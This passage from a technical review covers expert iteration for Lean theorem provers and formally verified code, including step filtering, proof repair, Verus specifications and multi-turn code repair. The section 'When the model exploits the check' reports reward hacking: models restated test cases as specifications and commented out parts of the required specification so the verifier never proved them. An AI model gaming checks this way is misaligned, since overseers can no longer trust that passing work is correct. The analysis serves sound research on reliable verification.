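Lean cannot do this filtering because it checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it is sensible. The filter also adapts to the model, so a step that is challenging in one round may count as obvious a few rounds later.

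One reason to remove obvious steps is efficiency. As with verdicts, the amount that training on a tactic changes the model is roughly proportional to 1 minus the tactic's probability, so 40 tactics with probability 0.98 have about the same effect as one with probability 0.2. Each obvious step therefore does little harm, though many of them could still add up.

Removing the surprising steps is riskier, because the good moves that only a tree search finds also have low probability. Case studies can show that many discarded steps are bad, but not how many good ones the filter removes. An ablation that removed only one end of the curve at a time would help to settle this, but Xin and colleagues report neither that ablation nor a run without the filter.

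### Retraining when progress stalls

Even with the filter, BFS-Prover-V2's performance levelled off after several rounds. Xin and colleagues attribute this to the prover having become good at certain kinds of proof, which training on its own successes kept reinforcing. More rounds of the same training would not supply the approaches it no longer tried.

Ordinary rounds make one pass over the new data, starting from the current best model and using a low learning rate. When progress stalls, the team carries out what they call a "soft reset":

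1. The current prover solves all the past problems again. Because it is now stronger, it often finds shorter and more direct proofs.
2. A stricter version of the step filter discards much more of the data than usual.
3. The remaining steps replace the old training data completely.
4. A new model, starting from a general pretrained checkpoint, trains on this set for three passes at a higher learning rate.

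Goedel-Prover instead restarts in every round and keeps its old proofs. Accumulation protects rare successes, but it can also preserve clumsy proofs from early rounds, which solving the problems again should replace. (A round that produces a very large amount of new data also triggers a restart in BFS-Prover-V2, but without the strict filtering.)

On miniF2F, the score repeatedly rises over several rounds, levels off, and drops after a reset. It then recovers over the next rounds and passes its previous peak. The final 7-billion-parameter model solved 82.4% of the test problems over repeated searches, compared with 73.0% for the first version at the same size. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 86.1%. It reached 95.1% when a separate language model broke theorems into smaller goals, so that result is weak evidence about the training method.

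Xin and colleagues attribute the drop after a reset to the smaller dataset and the loss of old habits. The filter may also contribute if it removes steps to which the current prover assigns high probability. The new model starts from a general checkpoint and may not assign those steps high probability, in which case later rounds would have to teach it some basic skills again.

The recovery is encouraging, but it doesn't show which part of the reset was responsible, because the new model differs from the old one in its starting weights, proofs, filter strictness and learning rate. There is also no control run that kept training through the plateau for an equal amount of computation. A good experiment would start several runs from the same plateau, with one continuing as before, one restarting on the old data, one restarting on the newly solved problems without strict filtering, and one doing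 the full reset.

The improvement from 73.0% to 82.4% can't be attributed to the reset alone either, because the second version also trained on about three times as many statements. As with Goedel-Prover, much of the gain may have come from new statements.

BFS-Prover-V2 shows that a long training run need not hurt performance on a different kind of mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained mainly on school competition problems, yet it solved 41.4% of ProofNet's test problems. This was the highest score in the comparison, ahead of a much larger DeepSeek model with 37.1%.

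In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2026) generate new practice problems when progress slows, and average the weights of several checkpoints to balance accuracy and variety.

### Learning from repaired proofs

Goedel-Prover and BFS-Prover-V2 discard failed proofs during expert iteration, but Goedel-Prover-V2 also learns to correct them using Lean's feedback. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, likewise train a prover to repair its own failed proofs. The prover receives a failed proof, with Lean's error messages inserted at the lines where the errors occurred, and writes a corrected version.

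One failed proof of the claim about 4^(n+1) + 20 was meant to show that 4^(n+1) always leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. It used induction on n + 1, starting from n + 1 = 0. But 4^0 is 1, so the first case was false, and Lean reported that it could not be proved. The repaired proof used induction on n instead, which made the first case 4 + 20 = 24.

Repairs can carry over between problems because provers tend to fail in similar ways. Three types of error message accounted for over half of one 8-billion-parameter prover's errors on miniF2F.

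Li and colleagues trained each prover in two stages. In the first, they paired failed and successful proofs of the same theorem, both written by the prover, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain how to turn the failed proof into the successful one. Claude saw the correct proof while writing, much as a model sees the answer in Zelikman and colleagues' rationalisation, so its explanations might not describe how anyone would find the repair. The second stage was expert iteration, in which the prover tried training problems and kept repairing its last attempt until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. These repairs corrected the newly trained prover's mistakes, which could differ from those of the original.

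In both stages, successful first attempts far outnumbered successful repairs. Training on everything would have given the prover relatively little practice at repair, while training on repairs alone might have damaged its ability to write a proof from scratch. Li and colleagues kept all the repairs and an equal number of randomly sampled first attempts. For Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, this gave 11,200 of each. Discarding the surplus loses little here because the prover could already produce those proofs. The same balancing would leave little training data for a code verifier that has almost stopped accepting, because there would be few acceptances to match.

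The table shows how many problems this prover solved with 64 attempts at each. "With repairs" means that some of the attempts corrected earlier ones.

| Training and search | MathOlympiadBench (360) | ProofNet (371) | PutnamBench (660) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first attempts only | 53 | 58 | 32 |
| Trained on first attempts, first attempts only | 45 | 71 | 28 |
| Original, with repairs | 92 | 98 | 46 |
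| After the first stage, with repairs | 94 | 98 | 47 |
| After expert iteration, with repairs | 109 | 88 | 63 |

On PutnamBench, allowing repairs let the prover solve 14 more problems before any further training. The first stage of training added one more, and the second stage, expert iteration, added another 16. The comparison between the two stages is the most useful because both provers used the same search. It suggests that training on the prover's own recent mistakes helped, but the second stage also supplied 6,700 more repairs, and more data from the first stage might have helped as well.

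Training only on successful first attempts had mixed results, even with 43,000 examples. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvement came from repairs rather than extra data. However, they tested the prover trained this way only on first attempts, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of provers that could make repairs. They also did not vary the balance between first attempts and repairs or train on repairs alone, so the benefit of an equal mixture is untested.

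Expert iteration also lowered the ProofNet score from 98 problems to 88, while the scores on both competition sets rose. The training problems came from Goedel-Prover's collection, which had earlier led to the same result of higher scores on competition mathematics and lower scores on textbook mathematics. The ten-problem drop could be partly noise, but the repeated pattern suggests that a prover can improve at competition problems for many rounds while getting worse at others.

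OProver, a 2026 system whose model card appears on AlphaNeural, trains on repairs over more rounds. Its 8-billion-parameter version, given 32 attempts per problem, improved from solving 79.5% of miniF2F to 86.2%, 87.0% and then 91.8%. Gains shrank steadily in *OptProver*, where later rounds ran into long proofs that left little room for error, but not in OProver. However, OProver's rounds also used reinforcement learning on the hardest unsolved problems, which may explain the large gain in the last round.

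## Expert iteration on code with formal specifications

Most experiments on code rely on unit tests, which are less reliable than Lean because a wrong program can pass them. Such a program then enters the filtered set, and the model learns to write more like it. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and the only test checks that the answer for 3 is "true". A program that answers "true" for 3 and "false" for every other number passes.

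### How errors in the tests spread

The damage depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability s, and a share f of its wrong programs pass the tests anyway. Wrong programs then make up

(1 − s)f / [s + (1 − s)f]

of the filtered set for that problem. If 2% of wrong programs pass, the results are:

| Chance of writing a correct program | Programs that pass | Wrong programs among those that pass |
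|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% |

With the same tests, very few of the passing programs are wrong on the easiest problem, but a large share are wrong on the hardest. This hurts methods that limit the number of solutions per problem. In a training set with equal numbers of these four kinds of problem, keeping every passing program gives a filtered set in which about 3% of programs are wrong. Keeping one passing program per problem raises that to about 21%, because the hard problems then count as much as the easy ones.

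Later rounds cannot remove the wrong programs, because they pass the same tests. If a model perfectly imitated its filtered set for the hardest problem, it would write a wrong program 66% of the time, but all its programs would pass, so the next round would keep the same proportions. Real fine-tuning does not imitate the filtered set perfectly, and training on correct solutions to other problems may lead the model to write fewer wrong programs.

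Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *AUXSPEC* of how often this happens. They had language models write Lean solutions to practice programming problems from LeetCode and ran each one on about three test inputs. A language model then judged 3,667 solutions that had passed every test, and rejected 717 of them (19.6%).

Many of the rejected solutions were not wrong. The judge rejected 234 for being too slow and another 198 for repeating a computation from the specification. Only 15 returned stored answers to the tested inputs. The other 270 used a counter that limits recursion, which could cut the computation short on longer inputs. The share of passing solutions that were wrong could therefore be from 0.4% to 7.8%, assuming that the judge missed none. The true share may be closer to the lower end, because Wang and colleagues later proved that the counter was large enough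 in all nine of the flagged solutions that reached their test set.

The pipeline overrode the judge after two retries, so 133 problems kept a solution that the judge had rejected. Five of those solutions returned stored answers.

### What a formal specification checks

A formal specification describes a program's required behaviour in logic. Preconditions define which inputs are allowed, and postconditions define what must be true of the output. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list is not empty. The postconditions are that no number in the list exceeds the result and that some number in the list equals it.

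Verus, a tool for checking Rust programs, turns the program and its specification into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them, the program meets the specification on every allowed input. The programmer usually has to add loop invariants, which are statements that hold on each pass through a loop. Here, the invariants are that the current maximum is at least as large as every number seen so far and is itself one of those numbers.

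Verus rejects programs that work only on the tested inputs, but the specification can still be wrong. Without the second postcondition above, a function that always returns the largest possible integer would pass. If the preconditions contradict each other, every program passes, because there are no allowed inputs on which it could fail. A program can also meet its specification but be far too slow to use.

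Verus can also reject a correct program if the program's invariants are too weak for the solver to complete the proof. No checker for a general programming language can accept every correct program and reject every wrong one. In expert iteration, wrongly rejecting a program loses one training example, whereas wrongly accepting one trains the model on incorrect code.

### Inventing new problems for the solver

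A model can also write new formal specifications to train on, since Verus needs no answer key. Wilf and colleagues use this in Propose, Solve, Verify (PSV), where a proposer writes specifications and a solver writes programs that meet them. Both start as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a small open model for code. Each round works as follows:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at every specification in the pool.
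2. Verus checks the attempts, and the training set keeps at most one verified program per specification.
3. Fine-tuning on this set starts again from the original model and produces a new solver.
4. The solver's success rate sorts the specifications into four classes: easy (at least 80%), medium (20% to 80%), hard (above zero but below 20%) and impossible (zero).
5. The proposer sees three examples from each class, labelled by difficulty, and writes a new specification of a requested difficulty. A quarter of the requests are for each class.
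6. The code removes duplicates and malformed specifications, and adds the rest to the pool.

The proposer is never fine-tuned and adapts only through the examples in its prompt. Only 47.7% of its distinct specifications were well-formed. Checking them before step 1 saved a great deal of computation, because the solver would otherwise have made ten attempts at each malformed one.

PSV keeps old specifications in its pool, but its solver writes new programs for them every round. Unlike Goedel-Prover, PSV can therefore lose a solution it found by luck.

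The main experiment started from Dafny2Verus, a set of 274 problems translated from another verification language. The table compares PSV with ordinary expert iteration on those problems, and with AlphaVerus, which puts 50 worked examples in the prompt and does no training. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@10, in per cent.

| Test problems | Prompting only | Expert iteration, fixed problems | PSV |
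|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 24.1 / 63.4 | 34.5 / 63.4 | 65.6 / 80.1 |
| MBPP | 6.5 / 24.6 | 11.0 / 31.2 | 25.3 / 41.5 |
| HumanEval | 7.2 / 18.0 | 11.0 / 20.0 | 16.2 / 23.1 |

The Dafny2Verus row uses the same problems for training and testing, although the solver never saw human-written solutions. The MBPP and HumanEval rows are better evidence of generalisation. Both benchmarks are sets of general Python exercises translated into Verus. PSV beat fixed-problem expert iteration on both, though the gain on HumanEval was much smaller.

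When Wilf and colleagues also trained directly on the 78 MBPP problems, ordinary expert iteration scored only 3.8% on them, while PSV scored 36.8%. Ordinary expert iteration had done better, at 11.0%, after training on Dafny2Verus. With so few problems and such a weak solver, there were probably too few verified programs to learn from, and the proposer helped by supplying problems the solver could manage.

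### Rounds, difficulty and verification

PSV's scores rose over the rounds on all three benchmarks. To separate the effect of the rounds from that of the extra problems, Wilf and colleagues fixed the total number of new problems and varied the number of rounds. With 1,000 new problems, pass@1 on Dafny2Verus was 21.0% after one round and 42.3% after five. With 4,000, it was 28.0% after one round and 46.9% after five. Five rounds with 1,000 problems beat one round with four times as many. However, five rounds also give the solver more attempts, because it retries the older problems each round.

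This differs from ReST-EM, where the first round brought most of the gain. The likely reason is that the 3-billion-parameter model could barely write Verus code at the start. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) reports that its pass@1 on Dafny2Verus was 0.4% with no examples in the prompt. Yang also fine-tuned the model in several stages, first on 68 demonstrations by stronger models and then on verified attempts from its own training runs. Accuracy rose from 0.4% to about 0.5%, then 2.8%, then 26.6%. The last stage used all 16,635 accumulated examples instead of only the newest, so the final jump may be due as much to the accumulated data as to the extra round. Either way, a model that starts near zero needs some successes before expert iteration can improve it much.

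Raising the number of problems per round from 4,000 to 32,000 also lifted pass@1 on Dafny2Verus from 59.5% to 74.3%. Solvers trained on Dafny2Verus improved from 21.8% to 32.0% on MBPP but stayed at about 14% on HumanEval. As with the theorem provers that became specialists in competition mathematics, adding more problems of one kind did not help with every other kind.

The ablations removed one part of PSV at a time. The table gives pass@1 in per cent after training on Dafny2Verus.

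| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| No difficulty labels in the proposer's prompt | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Same examples in every proposer prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| Training on all programs, verified or not | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Verification mattered most by far, but this ablation compares Verus with no check at all. A comparison with unit tests would be more useful. Tests would also remove most wrong programs, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the guarantee that a verified program works on every input.

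The difficulty labels helped only a little, perhaps because the proposer had limited control over difficulty. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems intended to be easy, 45% for those intended to be medium and 36% for those intended to be hard. Asking only for hard problems gave slightly worse results than asking for all four classes equally.

Using the same examples in every prompt did more harm. It reduced the share of unique specifications from 45% to 29%, and the full method ended up with about 2.5 times as many unique specifications as this variant. The loss may therefore come from having fewer problems as well as less variety.

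Wilf and colleagues chose expert iteration over GRPO because Verus sometimes rejects correct programs, and GRPO would train the model away from them. The concern is reasonable, but the task also requires a proof that Verus accepts, so a correct program with too weak a proof has failed part of the task. Yang later used a variant of GRPO on the same problems, with one model as both proposer and solver, and reached 74.3% on Dafny2Verus with a PSV-style prompt. That result comes from a single run with a different initial training stage, but it suggests that wrongly rejected programs are not a serious obstacle.

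### Training a model to write specifications

PSV's specifications are only for practice, so they do not have to match anyone's intention. Someone who wants a program for a particular job needs a specification that matches a description in ordinary language, and no proof assistant can check that match. Wang and colleagues train models to write such specifications in Lean, in a format called AuXSpec.

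The format pairs each postcondition with a version that a computer can run. One problem is to decide whether a list contains a run of at least two neighbouring numbers that add up to a multiple of k. The natural postcondition is that there are a start, an end and a whole number n such that the numbers in between add up to n times k. A computer can't try every n, so the executable version goes through the start and end positions in the list and tests whether each sum is divisible by k. A Lean proof can then show that the two versions agree on valid inputs.

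Unit tests can check a specification if it has an executable version. Each problem typically has three valid inputs with correct outputs, three invalid inputs and three wrong outputs. The specification must accept the first group and reject the other two.

Tests alone are also not enough to validate a specification. It could list the tested cases, or run an algorithm and require the same answer, which would make any mistake in the algorithm part of the definition of correctness. Wang and colleagues therefore add language model judges, which check that the specification matches the description and does not merely restate a solution. These two checks rejected 3.8% and 2.2% of specifications that had already passed the tests.

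The team reviewed 300 problems by hand for a test set and proved that a solution to each one was correct. They found errors in 22 problems (7.3%) that had passed both the tests and the judges. The training problems came from the same pipeline but did not get this review, so they probably contain errors at a similar rate.

### Three rounds of expert iteration

Larger models wrote the first training examples. Expert iteration with Qwen3.8-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model, added more. In each chain, the model wrote a specification or a program and revised it up to 8 times, or 16 in the last round, using compiler errors, failed tests and the judges' comments.

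| Source of samples | Chains | Accepted chains | Fine-tuning samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (LeetCode) | 5,239 | 2,268 | 3,610 |
| Round 2 (Codeforces) | 3,778 | 1,248 | 2,137 |
| Round 3 | 3,208 | 1,444 | 521 |
| Extra samples from all records | – | – | 384 |
| Total | 12,225 | 4,960 | 6,652 |

Of the 2,268 chains accepted in round 1, only 685 succeeded on the first attempt, and the other 1,583 needed repair.

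Only the last of the three rounds used a model trained on its own successes. Rounds 1 and 2 both sampled from a model that had trained only on the larger models' examples. Round 3 added few samples, partly because some of its chains were on problems that the team had reserved for reinforcement learning. About two thirds of the 19,492 samples in the final set came from the larger models.

Each new version started again from the original Qwen model and trained on all the data so far. With the larger models' LeetCode examples alone, pass@4 was 30.7% for specifications and 38.0% for programs. Adding round 1 raised these to 39.3% and 52.0%. This gain is good evidence for expert iteration because round 1 added thousands of samples but only 46 problems. The later data raised the specification score to 47.3% and lowered the program score to 48.7%. Those changes are weak evidence about the rounds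 themselves because the later data combined two rounds with new problems and more examples from the larger models.

Starting from the original model did not preserve its other abilities. Accuracy on AIME 25, a mathematics competition, fell from 84.1% to 31.0% after fine-tuning, whereas ReST-EM caused no major loss on general reasoning tasks. One possible cause is that most of AuXSpec's training data came from other models, with the reasoning rewritten to be short.

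### What reinforcement learning added

Wang and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model with online reinforcement learning on 8,579 new problems. Pass@1 for specifications rose from 18.7% to 65.7%, and accuracy on AIME 25 recovered to 69.3%. The reward gave partial credit, for example to a specification that compiled but failed a test. This let the model learn from some problems on which all 16 attempts failed. Plain expert iteration would have discarded those problems.

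To see whether the model could now solve new problems or had only become more reliable, the team allowed up to 256 attempts at each of the 300 test problems. The fine-tuned model solved 85.7% of them, and after reinforcement learning it solved 96.3%. Both models solved 256 problems, only the later model solved 33, only the earlier one solved 1, and neither solved 10. Lucky successes can distort such counts, as Xu and colleagues found with their untrained control, but they should affect both models and are unlikely to produce a split of 33 to 1.

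A more serious concern is that a problem counts as solved when a specification passes the tests and the judges, even if the specification is wrong. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong specification that passed, 256 attempts would produce at least one about 23% of the time. Pass@k at very large k therefore needs a more reliable checker than pass@1. Experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications from the models trained with reinforcement learning and found errors in 10.

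The comparison also does not show that expert iteration had reached its limit. Reinforcement learning used thousands of problems that were not in the fine-tuning data, and the earlier model's score was still rising slowly at 256 attempts. More rounds of expert iteration on those problems might have closed part of the gap.

### When the model exploits the check

Wang and colleagues also tested training without the judges. They ran reinforcement learning on a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model and gave full reward to any output that passed the tests. Pass@1 for specifications, which was still evaluated with the judges, rose from 10.1% to 35.8% by step 100. It then fell to 20.0% by step 150, even though about 85% of the specifications written in training were then earning full reward.

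The model had learned to restate the test cases in its prompt as the specification. The share of its test outputs with specifications that did not independently describe the problem rose from 1.9% at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. On Verina, a separate benchmark, it scored 88.4% when the prompt included the test cases and 52.0% when it did not. A rare trick that passed the check had become the usual answer, as in the calculation for hard problems above. Expert iteration might take longer to reach this point, because it updates the model only a few times, but its filter would accept the same specifications.

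Even formal verification can fail if the code around the verifier is carelessly written. In a side experiment, Yang trained one model with online reinforcement learning on a mixture of mathematics and Verus problems. Before running Verus, the training code checked that the required specification still appeared in the model's answer. The model learned to comment out part of the specification. The answer still passed this check because the text was there, but compilers ignore comments, so Verus never had to prove the commented-out part. For the function that finds the largest number, commenting out the second postcondition would again let the program return the largest possible integer.

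Yang fixed this by having the training code restore the required specification before compilation. In a new run, the model again improved on the Verus problems, and its mathematics performance held steady or rose. Verus had worked correctly throughout, but the model had been able to edit the statement it was supposed to prove. Expert iteration has the same weakness whenever the model's answer includes its own copy of the specification.

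## Correcting code over several turns with a learned verifier

In the theorem-proving experiments, provers learned to repair failed proofs from Lean's error messages. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025) trains models to repair Python programs in a similar way. Its method, µCODE, is a form of expert iteration in which a learned verifier, rather than the tests, chooses the programs that the model imitates.

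The model (the "generator") receives a problem and writes a complete program. The program is run on public tests, whose results are available to the generator. If it fails, the generator receives the error message and writes another complete program. Each attempt is a turn, and a rollout ends when a program passes the public tests or after three turns. Hidden private tests then determine whether the last program is correct.

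Jain and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should recognise palindromes. The first program compares only the first and last letters, so it wrongly accepts "abca". The second compares the first letter with the whole reversed word and wrongly rejects "bob". The third compares the word with its reverse, which is correct.

### Recovery in one step

Reinforcement learning over several turns requires estimating how much each early program contributed to a later success. µCODE avoids this by assuming that code generation is "one-step recoverable", meaning that the model can always write a correct program in the next turn, whatever it wrote before. For example, the third palindrome program would have been equally correct as a first attempt.

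Formally, V*(s) is the expected reward of the best possible generator from conversation s onwards, and Q*(s, y) is its expected reward if it must submit program y next. The advantage, A*(s, y) = Q*(s, y) − V*(s), is zero for the best choice of program and negative for any worse one.

Jain and colleagues define a task as one-step recoverable if A* is at most 1. Every task meets this condition as written, because A* is never positive, but their proof needs a limit on how negative A* can be. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later method that builds on the same assumption, states the condition as −1 ≤ A* ≤ 0. One mistake can then reduce the expected reward by at most 1, which is the reward for a correct program.

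Code generation meets this condition because whether a program is correct depends only on the problem x, not on the conversation. Jain and colleagues therefore set Q*(s, y) equal to R(x, y), which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and V*(s) equal to the highest R(x, y) of any program. These definitions ignore the chance of succeeding in a later turn, which would only make an early mistake matter less.

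The best action in every turn is then to write a correct program. The generator can learn this by imitating a correct program, without estimating long-term consequences. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε in each of T turns. If one mistake could ruin all the remaining turns, the expected loss could reach about εT(T + 1)/2, whereas with one-step recovery it is at most εT. Over 50 turns, these bounds are 1,275ε and 50ε. Over µCODE's three turns, they are only 6ε and 3ε, so the experiments can show little of this advantage.

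The theorem also concerns imitation of an expert that always chooses a correct program. It has no term for the mistakes of a learned verifier.

### The training loop

Each round of µCODE works as follows:

1. The current generator produces multi-turn rollouts on the training problems.
2. The public and private tests label every program as correct or wrong, and the programs join those from earlier rounds.
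3. A verifier trains on all of this data. It reads a problem and one program, without the conversation, and gives the program a score.
4. For each problem, the verifier scores every program collected so far, and the one with the highest score becomes the expert's answer, y*.
5. Every recorded turn for that problem receives y* as its new target.
6. Fine-tuning starts again from the original model and teaches the generator to write y* in each of those turns.

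Step 4 is a "local search" because it looks only at programs that the generator has already written.

The verifier learns from pairs of programs for the same problem, one correct (y⁺) and one wrong (y⁻). Its training loss is −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where R now stands for the verifier's score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the correct program scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. In a separate comparison, verifiers trained this way chose better programs than verifiers trained to predict whether each program was correct.

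The new target applies to first attempts as well as repairs, and to turns where the original program was already correct. The target may come from a different turn, rollout or round. Suppose the generator makes ten rollouts on one problem. One succeeds in the first turn, one succeeds in the third, and eight fail all three turns. All 28 turns receive the same target, y*. A filter that kept only successful rollouts would keep four programs, two of them wrong.

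µCODE therefore uses failed conversations as examples of situations from which to recover. Like label replacement, it overwrites what the model wrote, but the replacement is another of the model's own answers, not a known label.

The target is the same regardless of the error message, so a generator could do well in training by memorising one program per problem without using the feedback. This is a real possibility with only 374 training problems.

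### Results on two benchmarks

Jain and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the training problems of MBPP, then tested them on 500 other MBPP problems and the 164 problems of HumanEval. The main baseline, Multi-STaR, fine-tunes the original model on its own successful multi-turn rollouts. In the table, the first number is the percentage accuracy with one program per turn. The second is the accuracy with five candidates per turn, where the public test and a learned verifier determine which one is submitted.

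| Model and benchmark | Before training | Multi-STaR | µCODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MBPP | 38.9 / 48.5 | 36.7 / 47.9 | 37.9 / 50.7 |
| 1B, HumanEval | 29.3 / 34.3 | 33.5 / 39.6 | 35.4 / 41.7 |
| 8B, MBPP | 58.9 / 68.1 | 57.7 / 68.6 | 62.3 / 68.8 |
| 8B, HumanEval | 60.4 / 61.2 | 59.8 / 63.2 | 57.9 / 62.2 |

The gains are modest and uneven. µCODE beat Multi-STaR in all four comparisons with the smaller model, but its lead of 2.1 points on HumanEval amounts to three or four problems. With one program per turn, the smaller model scored slightly lower on MBPP than before training. The larger model gained 3.4 points there, but almost all of that gain disappeared when every method could choose among five candidates.

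µCODE ran for two rounds, whereas Multi-STaR used rollouts only from the original model, so some of µCODE's lead may come from the second round. The February 2025 preprint gives accuracy by turn and not by round, which leaves the second round's contribution unknown.

The small µCODE model kept improving from turn to turn on both benchmarks, while the baselines improved only marginally. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that µCODE makes better use of feedback. But each turn also adds five new candidates and another run of the public test, so accuracy could rise even if the generator ignored the error messages. This objection is weaker because the baselines had the same number of extra candidates, though µCODE's may simply have been more varied. A good control would give the µCODE generator 15 fresh attempts with no conversation.

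### Tests against the learned verifier

Jain and colleagues tested whether using a learned verifier to choose training targets helps, given that the tests already show which programs are correct. They trained three versions of the 1-billion-parameter generator: one on targets chosen by the verifier, one on programs that had passed all the tests, and one on both datasets combined. The version trained only on programs that passed the tests did worst. The version trained only on the verifier's choices did best on MBPP and about as well as the combined version on HumanEval.

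There are at least two possible reasons. When several programs pass, the verifier may select a cleaner or more typical one, which could be easier to learn from. The verifier also supplies a target when no program passes, so the generator trains on more problems, and training on a nearly correct program may still help. One could separate these explanations by letting the verifier select only from programs that passed. If that worked as well as µCODE, the extra problems would not be the reason.

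The verifier's advantage over tests did not carry over to choosing programs after training. The next table shows µCODE's accuracy with different ways of choosing among five candidates at each turn.

| Method of choice | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.9 | 31.5 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Verifier only | 45.1 | 35.4 | 64.3 | 60.4 |
| Public test only | 49.8 | 39.0 | 68.7 | 59.1 |
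| Public test, then verifier | 50.7 | 41.7 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

A single public test was more useful than the verifier in three of the four cases, partly because a correct program has to pass that test. The verifier added between 0.1 and 3.1 points when it chose among candidates that the test could not separate. It would be more valuable on tasks without tests.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can overrate a wrong program, and a wider search is more likely to include such a program. Suppose 30% of a generator's programs are correct, 68% are wrong and score below every correct one, and 2% are wrong but score above every correct one. Choosing the highest-scoring of N programs then succeeds with probability 0.98^N − 0.68^N. The success rate rises from 30% for one program to 76% for five and 81% for eight, then falls to 79% for eleven and 36% for fifty.

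µCODE shows a hint of this pattern. As the number of candidates per turn rose from 1 to 11, accuracy on MBPP levelled off from about five, and accuracy on HumanEval dipped above seven. On 164 problems, the dip could also be noise.

In training, a mistake by the verifier affects every turn of a problem. If it overrates a wrong program in the example with ten rollouts, all 28 turns receive a wrong target. A wrong program can also pass weak unit tests, but the verifier can select one that has already failed them.

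Such mistakes should be less common in training than on new problems, because the verifier has already trained on the same programs and their test results. The exception is a problem the generator has never solved. The verifier then has no correct program to compare with the wrong ones, so whichever it chooses will be wrong. Plain expert iteration would leave such a problem out.

Retraining the verifier in every round offers some protection. If the generator produces programs that the old verifier overrated, they fail the tests and the next verifier is trained on those failures. Jain and colleagues found that a verifier trained on the µCODE generator's own programs beat one trained on the original model's programs by up to 4.3%. At test time, a high verifier score also cannot end a rollout early, because the program must still pass the public test.

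### When recovery is harder

Under one-step recoverability, a perfect generator could solve every problem by the first revision, but real models recover much less often. In the COBALT experiments, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved 43.3% of 250 competition problems on its first attempt, 45.4% after one revision and 48.7% after eight. COBALT trains a model to write the next program in stored conversations, which raised these figures to 46.6%, 51.7% and 56.9%.

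An early design choice can make recovery difficult. One COBALT problem is to find the best way to rearrange up to 200,000 numbers by repeatedly removing neighbouring pairs. A model wrote a recursive program that tries every possible pair at every step, which would take far too long on a large input. Fixing individual lines would not help, because the problem needs a different algorithm. A perfect generator could discard the program and write that algorithm in the next turn, so the assumption still holds. But a real model may keep repairing the existing program.

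The problem is worse when requirements change during the conversation. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 542 tasks with eight turns each. After the first program, each turn asked the model to make a change, such as checking inputs, storing earlier results or turning the function into a class, without breaking anything that already worked. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had once been correct. The most common cause was a conflict between new code and earlier requirements.

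µCODE's proof does not directly cover this case, since correctness now depends on requests made during the conversation as well as on the original problem. The most reliable remedy was also a way to avoid recovering from bad code. It ran the earlier tests after each turn and, if they failed, returned to the last working program and let the model try once more. This raised final-turn quality from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.6% to 47.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and it was the only strategy that consistently helped all six models.

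Misleading feedback can turn a correct program into a wrong one. Chen and colleagues tested this in COBALT by swapping the expected outputs of two public tests on each of 184 problems, while leaving the hidden tests correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 60.5% after one revision and 51.2% after eight. GPT-5's fell from 82.4% to 71.4%, then fluctuated as the model alternately followed correct and incorrect feedback. On a task about prime numbers, one model had already changed its program to treat 2 as not prime. When another incorrect test treated 0 as prime, the model added a special case for 0 and kept the earlier mistake.

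The assumption technically holds here too, because a perfect generator would resubmit the correct program despite the false test. µCODE would still have trouble, because its rollouts stop early only when a program passes the public tests, so a correct program would never end the conversation early. In training, a program counts as correct only if it passes both public and private tests, so a contradictory public test would leave the verifier with no correct examples for that problem.

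If the false feedback appeared only in the conversation and the labels stayed accurate, µCODE's relabelling might help, since it would teach the generator to write a good program despite the bad advice. COBALT provides some evidence for this. When stored conversations with false feedback were added to the training data, and programs were still rewarded for passing the true tests, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the altered problems rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions. Without this data, it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. On a separate benchmark with accurate feedback, the model trained this way scored slightly lower, 37.4% compared with 38.0%, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it had become more reluctant to act on feedback.

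## Expert iteration compared with online reinforcement learning

Expert iteration and online reinforcement learning differ in how often they draw new samples and in whether they learn from failures. The first training step of GRPO, one of the most widely used online methods, is closely related to that of expert iteration, but the gap between the two methods is large in some experiments and almost zero in others.

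### GRPO on four samples

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO, an older method that trains a second model to predict rewards. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four programs and one passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The passing program gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the passing program and lowers that of the other three, in proportion to these advantages.

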